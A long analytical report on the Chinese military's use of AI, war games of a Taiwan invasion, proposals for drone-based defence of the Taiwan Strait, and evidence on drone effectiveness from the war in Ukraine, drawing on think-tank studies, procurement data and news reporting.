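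Wang and colleagues found AI in actual use in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of swarms and faster decisions. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. A university trial is still some way from a unit that can do this in combat. Wang and colleagues could often read only the abstracts of journal articles, and they could not reliably tell which articles mattered to commanders. They also concluded that the PLA's interests in AI do not differ much from those of other armed forces, which weakens any argument that the list reveals a Chinese plan.

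### Xi's instructions of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Xi chaired a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. The session covered military modernisation in general, and AI was one item. CSIS treats the topics of these sessions as a guide to the leaders' priorities. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) quotes Xi's call to make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system". Xi also asked for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions.

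Headlines about Xi's remarks on military modernization differed by audience. The English summary from the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), left out AI. Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) led with corruption, which has directly affected weapons buying. Li Shangfu, who lost his post as defence minister in 2023, had earlier run the PLA's equipment department. Gokce's longer summary, *China’s Xi urges modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2026), gives as much space to Party control and honest contracting as to technology. Neither Xinhua nor Gokce reports Xi mentioning the United States.

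The session confirms that AI has a settled place in Xi's guidance to the PLA, though the word "gradually" does not suggest a crash programme. Xi stressed the date 2027, the PLA's centenary. In its December 2025 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon judged that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Pentagon writes these reports for Congress, which sets its budget, so it has a reason to take Chinese deadlines at face value. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 10, 2026* (2026) reported that the PLA may be discussing a "technological strategy" that gives AI priority.

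### Reactions to the Third Offset and Replicator

The 2019 white paper is the clearest official statement that American technology worries Beijing. It accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" and warned that China faced "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap".

The timing also fits, since Hagel began the Third Offset in 2014 and China's AI plan followed less than three years later. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, found in a 2017 study that early Chinese thinking about AI in war drew on a close examination of American projects, including the Third Offset. But she also pointed to the victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, over the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. PLA strategists took this as a sign that machines might one day handle the complexity of command. Even without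 the Pentagon's projects, commercial progress would probably have drawn the PLA towards AI, though perhaps more slowly.

Replicator, announced in August 2023, came too late to have started China's work on autonomous weapons. By then Xi had been urging intelligentization for almost six years, and Chinese companies were already selling drones by the million. Replicator may have sped up particular projects, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Probasco and colleagues connect a Chinese programme to it. Hicks's office also kept Replicator's details secret, partly to avoid giving China something to react to.

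PLA authors describe American weapons in general as a reason for concern. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argued in 2024 that once an unnamed "hegemonic country" fields autonomous weapons widely, it will intervene abroad more readily because it risks less. This is the security dilemma from China's point of view. They also expect clusters of uncrewed systems to become the main actors in war, and PLA universities are working on such clusters. When Google loosened its limits on military uses of AI in February 2025, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against opening Pandora's box. That post was propaganda for a wide audience, and it is hard to reconcile with what the PLA's own journals publish.

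Other writers treat AI as an opportunity. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the PLA's high command, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 about opening a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. A military that hopes to overtake its rivals is competing with them, but it would not necessarily stop developing military AI if they did.

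### What the PLA asks for and who supplies it

The PLA posts some of its procurement notices on public websites, mainly to reach companies that have not worked for it before. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) drew on a sample of 343 AI-related notices and found the PLA working on autonomous undersea vehicles and on ways to jam and blind American sensor networks. Later studies have used much larger samples.

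Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. Most were small, many allowed only three to six months for the work, and none was for a major weapon. They take this as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, map the background noise of the sea and track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor. It also sought algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits and interfere with their signals. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at distances over 320 kilometres, about twice the width of the Taiwan Strait.

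Among the purchases, the requests about submarines and satellites are the best evidence that China is responding to the United States, which has led in both areas for decades. On this evidence, China is using AI to counter long-standing American military power, including submarines that could defeat an invasion fleet or threaten China's own nuclear forces. It could have made these requests even if the Pentagon had no AI projects.

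The PLA would have reason to buy much of the rest even without an American rival. Some units wanted face recognition for their own gates, and one request was for more than 1,000 cameras. Others wanted software to search phones for signs of online gambling, or portable systems for making deepfakes in Tibet. Requests for decision-support systems are common, and Probasco and colleagues attribute the PLA's particular interest in them to doubts about its own officers.

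The total of 9,000 includes requests for virtual reality, data storage and smart manufacturing as well as AI in the ordinary sense. The researchers did not count requests by purpose, because too many were vague. They assumed that requests about the sea had a military or security use because the PLA made them, but charts of currents and fog also help ships sail safely. They do not cite individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders cannot check the quotations. A request also does not show that anyone delivered a working product, so "arsenal" is a strong word in the title of the same researchers' *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026).

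Contract awards are a step closer to delivery. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyses 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 with a listed price totalled $535.5 million, roughly 0.1 percent of China's declared defence spending over the period. The data exclude classified contracts, so the true total is larger.

Private firms do many small jobs for the PLA, while the old defence industry keeps the big ones. Altogether, 1,560 organisations won contracts, and 338 won at least two. Almost three-quarters of those repeat winners were companies that declare no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, including 20 for iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition firm. People often cite these numbers as evidence that private firms now supply the PLA's AI, but state-owned companies took about 63 percent of the stated money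 that went to repeat winners, and private firms took 26 percent. The average state contract was worth about $750,000, more than four times the private average. The state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most in its category.

Spending grew, but not explosively. From May to December 2024, the number of awards was 20 percent higher than in the same months of 2023, and their value was 12.5 percent higher. China's declared defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in both years, which is above the rate Wallace considered normal but below his 10 percent threshold for an arms race. Outside estimates of the true budget are higher and differ on how much it grew.

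### DeepSeek and American chips

Chinese companies release some of the world's best open-weight language models, which anyone can download and adapt. The PLA has taken an interest in the best known of these firms, DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on its models, with private firms winning most of the contracts. Reuters (2025) saw a dozen PLA tenders that year naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, a model from Alibaba. These numbers are small for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, by Cheung and Lau's count.

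The PLA wants language models mostly for office and intelligence work. According to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a PLA unit sought a DeepSeek system in August 2025 to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek as part of a system to command a cluster of uncrewed vehicles, a rare overlap between the competition in chatbots and the competition in drones. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, judged that the PLA and its suppliers had very likely built intelligence tools on foreign models as well as Chinese ones.

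PLA experts disagree about how far to trust DeepSeek. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise it for needing little computing power, which could let it run near the front when jamming cuts the link to a data centre. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy say DeepSeek's R1 model is too big for small drones. They consider the V3 model better suited to them but weaker at reasoning, although the two models have the same number of parameters. Cheung and Lau report that V3 has also sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

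DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, and the PLA also seeks such chips directly. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, enough to fill two servers, to run DeepSeek and Qwen in research on radar and infrared signatures. American law bars the export of H100s to China. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests for American AI hardware from 2023 to 2026, but the documents do not show how many succeeded.

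Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, says that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick, who argue for tighter controls, published their evidence two days before a House committee took up bills to impose them. The documents support a claim between these positions. Some PLA units want Nvidia's chips enough to ask for them in public, while others are moving away from them. Sunny Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this.

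### What appeared in Beijing in September 2025

On 3 September 2025 China held a military parade in Beijing to mark the 80th anniversary of Japan's surrender. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the uncrewed systems on show. They included ground vehicles, four-legged robots that the Chinese press calls wolves, and underwater drones, two of them very large. Trucks carried uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets.

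Chinese officials said before the parade that everything on display was in active service. Outsiders cannot confirm that from a parade, because a truck could be carrying a working aircraft, a prototype or a full-size model. The evidence of active service is strongest for the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone that China first paraded in 2019. Wang and colleagues cite footage of one flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The footage doesn't show how much the drone does for itself, because an operator on the ground or in the fighter could be steering it. There is little public evidence that regular units operate the newer drone wingmen or the big submersibles. These may be about as far along as the American wingmen, which are still being tested.

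The parade's publicity used the word "intelligent" broadly. Before the event, *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, praised the parade's high degree of intelligentization and gave three examples: the uncrewed weapons, the use of simulation to rehearse the parade, and AI that registered and monitored the equipment.

A parade is staged, but it still shows what China's leaders want Washington and Taipei to believe China can do. It also proves that someone has at least designed these machines, though it doesn't show how many exist, how reliable they are or how far they can travel. Some of the audience had their own reasons to be impressed, because American officers and contractors who want money for drone wingmen benefit when China parades one on a truck.

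### Drone factories and the parts American makers need

China's advantage in drone manufacturing is easier to verify than anything in the parade. DJI and its suppliers make far more small drones than any American firm, at much lower prices, and the PLA can buy from the same factories. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for DJI drones and for robot dogs from Unitree, another Chinese company. RAND researchers have suggested that AI may favour quantity over quality in future wars by letting a few people direct large numbers of cheap machines. If so, China would gain most because of its manufacturing capacity.

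Most of what those factories make today could not cross the Taiwan Strait, and neither could the small drones in the Pentagon's order. The factories' skills and parts are easier to adapt to larger aircraft than their current products are.

American manufacturers need many Chinese drone parts. China makes most lithium batteries and about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in drone motors. In October 2024 Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American maker of small drones, after it sold some to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. Since 2020 American law has barred the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese cameras, radios or flight controllers, but the ban did not cover motors. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

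In a war, the supply from China would presumably stop, and the United States would have to fight with what it had in stock or could build without China. This gives Washington a reason to subsidise a drone industry, largely independent of Chinese weapons. The reason would hold even if the PLA had no interest in intelligentized warfare, and even for drones that the Pentagon wants because of Ukraine.

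### Weaknesses that PLA authors admit

Bresnick reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty of these came from PLA authors and 16 from the defence industry. Many authors thought China was behind the United States. They complained of poor military data, inadequate high-end sensors, weak testing standards, and networks that might not survive a serious war. Several did not trust the AI and feared it might hit friendly forces, kill civilians or widen a conflict.

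The later articles in RAND's review again describe a shortage of data. Few records exist of complex air combat, and sensors work badly under water, so researchers use synthetic data or algorithms that can learn from small samples. Authors also warn of hallucinations and of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software has selected. They are a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But Wang and colleagues found little on escalation or on AI that escapes human control. They could not tell whether PLA researchers neglect these risks, leave them to civilians or discuss them in secret journals. The authors Bresnick reviewed had raised escalation a few years earlier, so the gap may be partly due to the choice of articles, or to censorship.

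These admissions deserve more weight than the boasts, because criticising the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career. But they can also be self-interested, since an engineer who writes that the PLA lacks good sonar data may want a grant to collect some.

Personnel are a harder problem for the PLA than data. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software that offers such officers ready-made options is attractive, but they would need good judgement to reject a bad one. The command system may also prevent them from acting on their own judgement. RAND (2026) argues that shared control between commanders and the Party slows decisions, and that micromanagement may leave front-line units with autonomy in name only. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick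 doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled staff.

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its officers have little combat experience and its engineers have little combat data for training AI. It may be trying to get some of both from Russia. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) relays a report in *The Economist* that PLA soldiers trained in drone warfare and urban combat at a Russian base near Volgograd, home to an army that has fought extensively in Ukraine. The report relies on anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence. If it is right, the soldiers learned how drones are used in trench and urban warfare, which would help them after a landing on Taiwan but not in finding American submarines.

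## War games of a fight over Taiwan

Analysts use war games to judge whether the weapons the two armed forces want would stop an invasion of Taiwan. In these games, people play the two sides, and rules or referees decide what happens to their forces. Analysts rely on them because no country has yet attempted a landing against large numbers of precision weapons, and budgets, procurement notices and parades show what each side wants to have but are little help in predicting how an invasion would go.

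### How a military war game works

A typical game has three teams. Blue plays the United States and its allies, Red plays China, and a control team runs the game. In each turn Blue and Red decide where to send their forces. The control team then works out the results, a step called adjudication, and the next turn starts from the new position. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes a game at CSIS in August 2022. Retired officers, think tank experts and government officials stood over two maps of the Pacific, one for each side, and a third map, of Taiwan, was in another room.

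The quality of a war game depends heavily on its rules for deciding outcomes. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) explain that they based some rules of the CSIS game on history and others on weapons data. They used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could land troops. They also assumed that a ship's interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping an incoming missile, so two interceptors fired at the same missile have a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

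After several such attempts, only about 6 percent of subsonic missiles hit a ship under the standard rules. In real attacks since 1967, 27 percent of the missiles fired at ships that were alert and defending themselves hit their targets. The designers therefore wrote an alternative rule with a 25 percent hit rate. Playing a game many times with different assumptions helps show which assumptions matter most.

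### CSIS's invasion and blockade games

CSIS ran its invasion game 24 times. The simulated war began in 2026, and most runs covered about three weeks of fighting in six turns. The designers scored each run by whether Taiwan kept its autonomy, on a scale from Chinese victory through three kinds of stalemate to Chinese defeat.

In most scenarios the United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the invasion. The designers played the scenario they thought most likely three times. China lost decisively in two of these runs, and its troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third it captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it from using the port, and its position was hopeless by the 21st day. China lost at least 90 percent of its amphibious fleet each time. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships.

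Cancian and colleagues list four conditions for a successful defense of Taiwan: Taiwan has to resist, and the United States has to join within days, use its bases in Japan, and have enough long-range anti-ship missiles. China won when Taiwan fought alone.

Submarines, bombers and fighters did most of the damage to the Chinese fleet, and the main recommendations do not mention cheap attack drones, so the game is weak evidence for or against such drones. It does show the task they would face, which is to disable most of an amphibious fleet within a few weeks.

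CSIS later ran 26 games about a blockade. According to CSIS's *Report Launch*, they opened with Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarding and seizing merchant ships. In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham found that China could cause serious hardship, especially by cutting off Taiwan's energy, but that any blockade created pressure to escalate and could lead to a large war. Drones built to hit landing ships near the beach would have fewer targets in a blockade, because China's ships could stay much farther out.

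### Games that tested drones

Some of the strongest claims for drones come from RAND. In The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive in Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, RAND analyst David Ochmanek described simulations, some of them run with the US Air Force, of large swarms of small, cheap aircraft that share data. A 2020 RAND report concluded that hundreds of such drones could guide American anti-ship missiles to an invasion fleet, according to *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Drones in that role locate ships for expensive missiles to sink, so even "decisive" drones would not replace the missiles that CSIS recommends.

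The Mitchell Institute, which belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, has run a series of war games about drone wingmen. In a July 2023 game, three Blue teams overwhelmingly chose to use the wingmen to disrupt and confuse the Chinese side, according to Inside Defense. The wingmen also made China use up large numbers of missiles, according to *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) presents the results.

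These games are better evidence about how to use wingmen than about whether to buy them. The Mitchell Institute's *CCA Wargame Rollout Briefing* (2024) explains that the series assumed a need to refine the aircraft's requirements and develop ways of using them. The participants concluded that wingmen are valuable only in addition to the crewed aircraft already planned, which suits an association that supports the Air Force. The launch panel included an executive from General Atomics, which builds one of the prototypes.

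CNAS used a tabletop exercise, a looser format than the CSIS game, to work out how each side might use drones. It concluded that China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan to benefit from them, because it already had a large and varied fleet and would be fighting close to home. American drones would need long range, which makes them more expensive. CNAS also judged that drones alone would not win the war.

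*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a more recent game about underwater drones, which the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, held over two days in November 2025. Blue had AI-controlled submersibles with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, a type still in development.

In the first turn, China tried to make all air and sea cargo for Taiwan pass through the mainland for inspection. Blue sent its drones to watch, but this did not change Red's plans. In the second, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship, and then an unidentified underwater weapon sank the frigate. Red assumed that the Americans were involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan. Open fighting followed in the third turn, and China destroyed the drones in the shallow, narrow Taiwan Strait faster than replacements could arrive. The drones did much better in the Luzon Strait,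 south of Taiwan, where swarms of them sank Chinese ships.

The organisers concluded that the drones would be useful but not decisive. That conclusion depended partly on the control team's ruling that a single drone would do limited damage because its warhead was small. Blue's leader later argued that the ruling might have undervalued large numbers of drones, which could work as a moving minefield in waters that other American forces could not enter.

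### Why a game cannot give the odds

The designers chose how many optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to play, so "most of 24 runs" is not a probability of victory. If they had added ten runs in which Japan closed its bases to American aircraft, China would probably have won more often, even though nothing in the real world had changed.

Repeating a game does not correct a mistake in its rules. Before the Vietnam War, tests suggested that the American AIM-7 air-to-air missile would hit 71 percent of the time. In combat it destroyed its target 9 percent of the time. A hundred games based on the test figure would have produced similar results, all of them wrong. The CSIS game has a similar weakness. Its standard rules assume that the JASSM-ER, a long-range missile that the United States owns in large numbers, has some ability to hit moving ships. The designers say that this is very uncertain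 and would greatly affect the outcome.

Some of the biggest uncertainties are political, and designers usually settle them before the game starts. The CSIS game mostly assumed that Taiwan would resist and that the United States would fight, so it could not measure how likely either was. The Pentagon's games are secret, but analysts and organisers have said that China often wins them, according to The Washington Times (2023). This need not contradict CSIS's results, because a game meant to train officers or expose weaknesses may start from a harder position than one meant to compare outcomes.

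War games are more useful for finding problems than for predicting outcomes, and Cancian and colleagues say their own method is not predictive. About 90 percent of the aircraft losses in the CSIS games happened on the ground, which is a good reason to build shelters and spread aircraft out, however likely war is.

### Hellscape, step by step

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". He said uncrewed systems would make the Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month" and give other American forces time to arrive. The Chinese amphibious fleet lasted no more than a week in CSIS's optimistic scenarios and could last a month in the pessimistic ones, so the delay Paparo wants would cover most of the period that decides whether a landing succeeds.

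Paparo's plan relies on classified weapons. *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a CNAS report (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), sets out a detailed public version. Pettyjohn and Campbell redesigned the plan for Taiwan's own forces, partly because the United States might not intervene. Their version is a proposal for Taiwan to test and refine.

The first step is to find the fleet. Balloons or high-flying drones over central and eastern Taiwan could watch for it, and small underwater drones could send short warnings. Picking out the most valuable ships would be much harder, because Chinese militia boats would probably carry radar reflectors and false heat sources as decoys. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest letting long-range drones attack any ship they meet. These drones would be autonomous weapons under the reading that the chair of the UN expert group gave in 2026, because the machine chooses from a class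 of objects. They would waste many hits on decoys and could endanger neutral ships still in the area.

The drones can get within range more easily from Taiwan than from Guam. The outer zone of the plan runs from 80 to 40 kilometres off the coast. Attack drones would need a range of at least 300 kilometres to take off from many parts of the island and search for targets. Drone boats would need about 750 kilometres to come round from the east coast, but Taiwan's longest-range model has a range of about 600. Between 40 and 5 kilometres, mines would slow the landing craft while salvos of drones attacked them. In the last 5 kilometres, which take about ten minutes to cross, and on the beach, soldiers could use small drones and rockets against targets they can see.

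Jamming affects these zones differently. Near the beach, an operator can choose a target, and software can steer the drone to it even if the radio link fails. In the outer zone, there may be no link. Many drones in Ukraine use optical guidance, but it is unlikely to work well over the sea, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want small radar seekers. These would presumably raise the price. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons because communication would be impossible in such places. Aquatic Tiger did not settle how anyone would authorise an attack by a submerged drone, and Garlauskas notes that current Pentagon restrictions might be hard to satisfy without a link.

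Many weapons have to arrive at nearly the same time to get through a fleet's defences. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose salvos of 15 to 20 drones from different directions against landing craft, and mixtures of drones, decoys and cruise missiles against better-defended ships. Taiwan's air defence units would fire at Chinese aircraft at the same moment to protect the launch crews. If jamming cuts the links between these units, they would have to rely on timing agreed beforehand, even though the fleet keeps moving.

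Resupply may be the hardest step. The plan calls for tens of thousands of drones, but Taiwan can make only about 8,000 to 10,000 small ones a year, though it aims to make 180,000 a year by 2028. CSIS estimates that China could cut the island off for weeks or months. Taiwan would therefore have to begin the war with most of what it needed. It would also have to replace its mines each time China cleared a path through them.

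### An illustrative salvo

The calculation below is an illustration with assumed numbers, not a forecast. Taiwan launches 1,000 drones at a fleet of 100 ships. Each drone costs $35,000, the price of an American LUCAS. Half of them break down, get lost or find no ship. The fleet fires either one or two interceptors at each of the rest. Each interceptor costs an assumed $500,000 and has a 70 percent success rate, the figure from the CSIS game. Every drone that survives hits a ship.

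| | One interceptor per drone | Two interceptors per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that reach the fleet | 500 | 500 |
| Drones shot down | 350 | 455 |
| Hits | 150 | 45 |
| Ships disabled, if each needs five hits and the drones share out targets perfectly | 30 | 9 |
| Ships disabled, if each needs five hits and the hits fall at random | About 2 | Almost none |
| Ships disabled, if each random hit has a one-in-five chance of disabling a ship | About 26 | About 9 |
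| Cost of the drones | $35 million | $35 million |
| Cost of the interceptors | $250 million | $500 million |

Taiwan comes out ahead financially in every case, but in some cases it hardly slows the invasion. If 150 hits are spread at random over 100 ships, most ships take one or two hits and very few take five. Coordinating the drones could therefore matter as much as the number of drones.

How ships respond to damage matters just as much. Random attacks work fairly well if a small warhead can disable a ship by striking its radar or bridge, but they mostly fail if damage has to build up. Pettyjohn and Campbell use the one-in-five figure for a drone with a larger warhead than LUCAS's. They estimate that 100 drones would damage only two or three ships, while 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage another seven or so.

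The assumption about interceptors favours Taiwan in one way, because slow drones are easier to shoot down than missiles and ships can use guns, which cost much less to fire. But a fleet can run out of interceptors. A Type 052D, one of China's most common destroyers, has 64 missile launch cells, so 1,000 interceptors would fill the cells of about sixteen such ships. A second salvo soon afterwards might meet a much weaker defence.

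### Whether drones would deter China

Deterrence by denial depends on what Chinese leaders expect. Thousands of drones would make an invasion harder to plan and would probably require more ships and escorts. Drones might also make American intervention more believable. Cancian and colleagues warn that China might risk an invasion if it thinks the United States is unwilling to accept heavy losses, and uncrewed weapons would put fewer Americans at risk.

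Secrecy weakens deterrence, since a weapon cannot deter China if China does not know about it. In Aquatic Tiger the submersibles were hard to detect, which helped them get into position but made them nearly useless as a deterrent. Publicity also carries a risk, because PLA researchers search American defence publications for weaknesses in drones, according to CNA (2025), an American research organisation. It is difficult to show that a weapon works without showing how to defeat it, especially if it has no combat record at sea. Pettyjohn and Campbell still favour some openness, and want Taiwan to publish an unclassified review of its plans for drone warfare.

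The leader of the Red team in Aquatic Tiger, a former American intelligence analyst who specialised in China's military, thought the submersibles could shape a Chinese operation but not deter it. The analyst expected Beijing to decide to attack for political reasons, and PLA planners then to adjust for drones they already expected. This is one American's informed opinion about one type of drone. The analyst also treated the decision to attack as largely separate from the chance of success, but a PLA warning to Xi that a landing would probably fail could affect that decision.

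China could also launch drone swarms at American warships from land, ships or aircraft, as CNA points out, and cheap drones could help it find Taiwan's launchers. But the PLA's readiness is unclear. John Chen and Emilie Stewart, two defence analysts, found no public evidence that Chinese swarm prototypes were fully operational in regular units, according to The Washington Times (2025). If both sides used swarms, Taiwan could still benefit more, provided its drones survived long enough to be used, because defenders on land can hide and a fleet in the strait cannot.

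Drones kept on Taiwan might not survive the start of a war. Every CSIS invasion run opened with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Small drones on trucks are much easier to hide than jets or frigates, but a warehouse full of them is an obvious target. CNAS suggested that the United States consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war, and warned of the political risk. Such stores would largely solve the problem of distance, but they could also give China a reason to strike early, or to attack before deliveries were complete. Drones would deter best if Taiwan had large numbers of them, spread out and with trained crews, before a crisis began.

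A convincing defence against invasion might lead China to coerce Taiwan in other ways. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) argues that Taiwan is better prepared for a full invasion than for pressure short of war, such as damage to its undersea cables, and that this makes invasion less attractive to Beijing. China could also blockade the island or bombard it from the mainland, and drones meant to attack landing craft would do little against either.

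## What the war in Ukraine shows, and what carries over to the Pacific

The war in Ukraine offers more evidence about cheap drones than any other war. Both armies now use millions of drones a year. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, they have seen how often drones break down, lose contact with their operators or miss, which war game designers have to assume. But most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to make drones look effective. Most of the fighting is also on land, so the evidence may apply less to the Pacific.

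### How a piloted attack drone works

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries a camera and up to 1.5 kilograms of explosives. The pilot watches the camera's view through goggles and steers the drone into the target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) described six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team. The drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator followed the video and talked the pilot towards the target. A sortie cost about $500 in equipment and, in good conditions, took around 15 minutes from request to impact.

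An FPV drone needs two radio signals, one to carry the pilot's commands and one to bring back the video. Both work best with a clear line of sight between the drone and the operator, who may be 10 kilometres away. As the drone dives, trees, buildings and hills get in the way, so the link often fails in the last seconds of the flight.

Electronic warfare makes this worse. Jammers drown out the pilot's commands by broadcasting strong noise on the drone's frequencies. According to CSIS's March 2025 study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover whole areas. Ukraine's own jammers also sometimes grounded Jajcay's team for hours.

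By Jajcay's count, the drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43 percent of the sorties the team flew. Russian jamming brought down 31 percent. Ukrainian jamming caused about 3 percent to fail, and interference from other drones at least another 3 percent. In about 10 percent, the drone hit its target but the warhead did not go off. The team also turned down missions it expected to fail because of weather, faults or jamming. Counting those missions as well, the success rate was between 20 and 30 percent. Another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone, had already struck most of the targets.

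### Cables, target lock and stored maps

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by sending commands and video along a thin glass thread that unwinds behind them. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, dates the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024 and reports that Ukraine copied it a week later. By January 2026 these drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and some have since flown 40 to 50. They can also search basements and tunnels, where radio fails. But the spool is heavy, the thread catches on trees, and the drone cannot easily circle a target. Jajcay put the cost of a model with 10 kilometres of cable at about twice that of a radio drone.

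Software can steer a drone through the last part of its flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot steered a drone towards a moving car, selected the car and waited for a red flash that confirmed the lock. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and a small onboard computer kept correcting the course until the drone reached the car. This "terminal guidance" covers about the last 500 metres. Portable jammers have a shorter range, so the drone can lock on before it enters the jamming. A wide-area jammer can still bring it down before it locks on.

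VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the village of Borysivka in which Russian jamming defeated two ordinary drones. A third, an American-designed Bumblebee with terminal guidance, lost its link near the ground but still hit the warehouse its pilot had chosen.

Drones on longer flights also need a way to navigate when Russian forces jam or fake satellite signals. Some compare the roads, rivers and landscape below them with stored satellite images, as the Ukrainian defence ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Such methods do not protect every drone. In June 2026 French fighters shot down a drone over Latvia, probably a Ukrainian one that Russian jamming had diverted, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 8, 2026*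 (2026).

### Production, losses and drones per hit

Molloy reports that Ukraine made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPVs in 2025, a 900-fold increase. The Institute for the Study of War puts Ukraine's 2025 production lower, at close to three million, and Russia's at around two million. Molloy also reports that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or at least 2.4 million in total. That total fits the lower production figure better, unless a large share of the drones stayed in storage or never worked. Jajcay found that a quarter of the team's drones had faults that kept them from taking off.

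Molloy estimates that drones cause about 80 percent of casualties, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* gives 75 to 85 percent at the front. But Molloy also writes, in a passage about artillery, that guns and rockets still cause most casualties, which contradicts the 80 percent figure.

Molloy attributes 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses to small drones, counting both damaged and destroyed items. A commentary co-written by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt attributes 90 percent of destroyed tanks and armoured vehicles to drones (Schmidt 2025). Schmidt invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine. These shares do not show that drones kill more efficiently than shells, because some of Ukraine's reliance on drones came when it was short of shells.

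The most widely quoted estimate, from CSIS, is that terminal guidance raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The table converts these rates into numbers of drones. Its last column assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently.

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance (CSIS) | 10–20% | 5–10 | 11–22 |
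| Highly skilled pilots (CSIS) | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 4–7 |
| One team, 2024–25 (Jajcay) | 43% | 2.3 | 5 |
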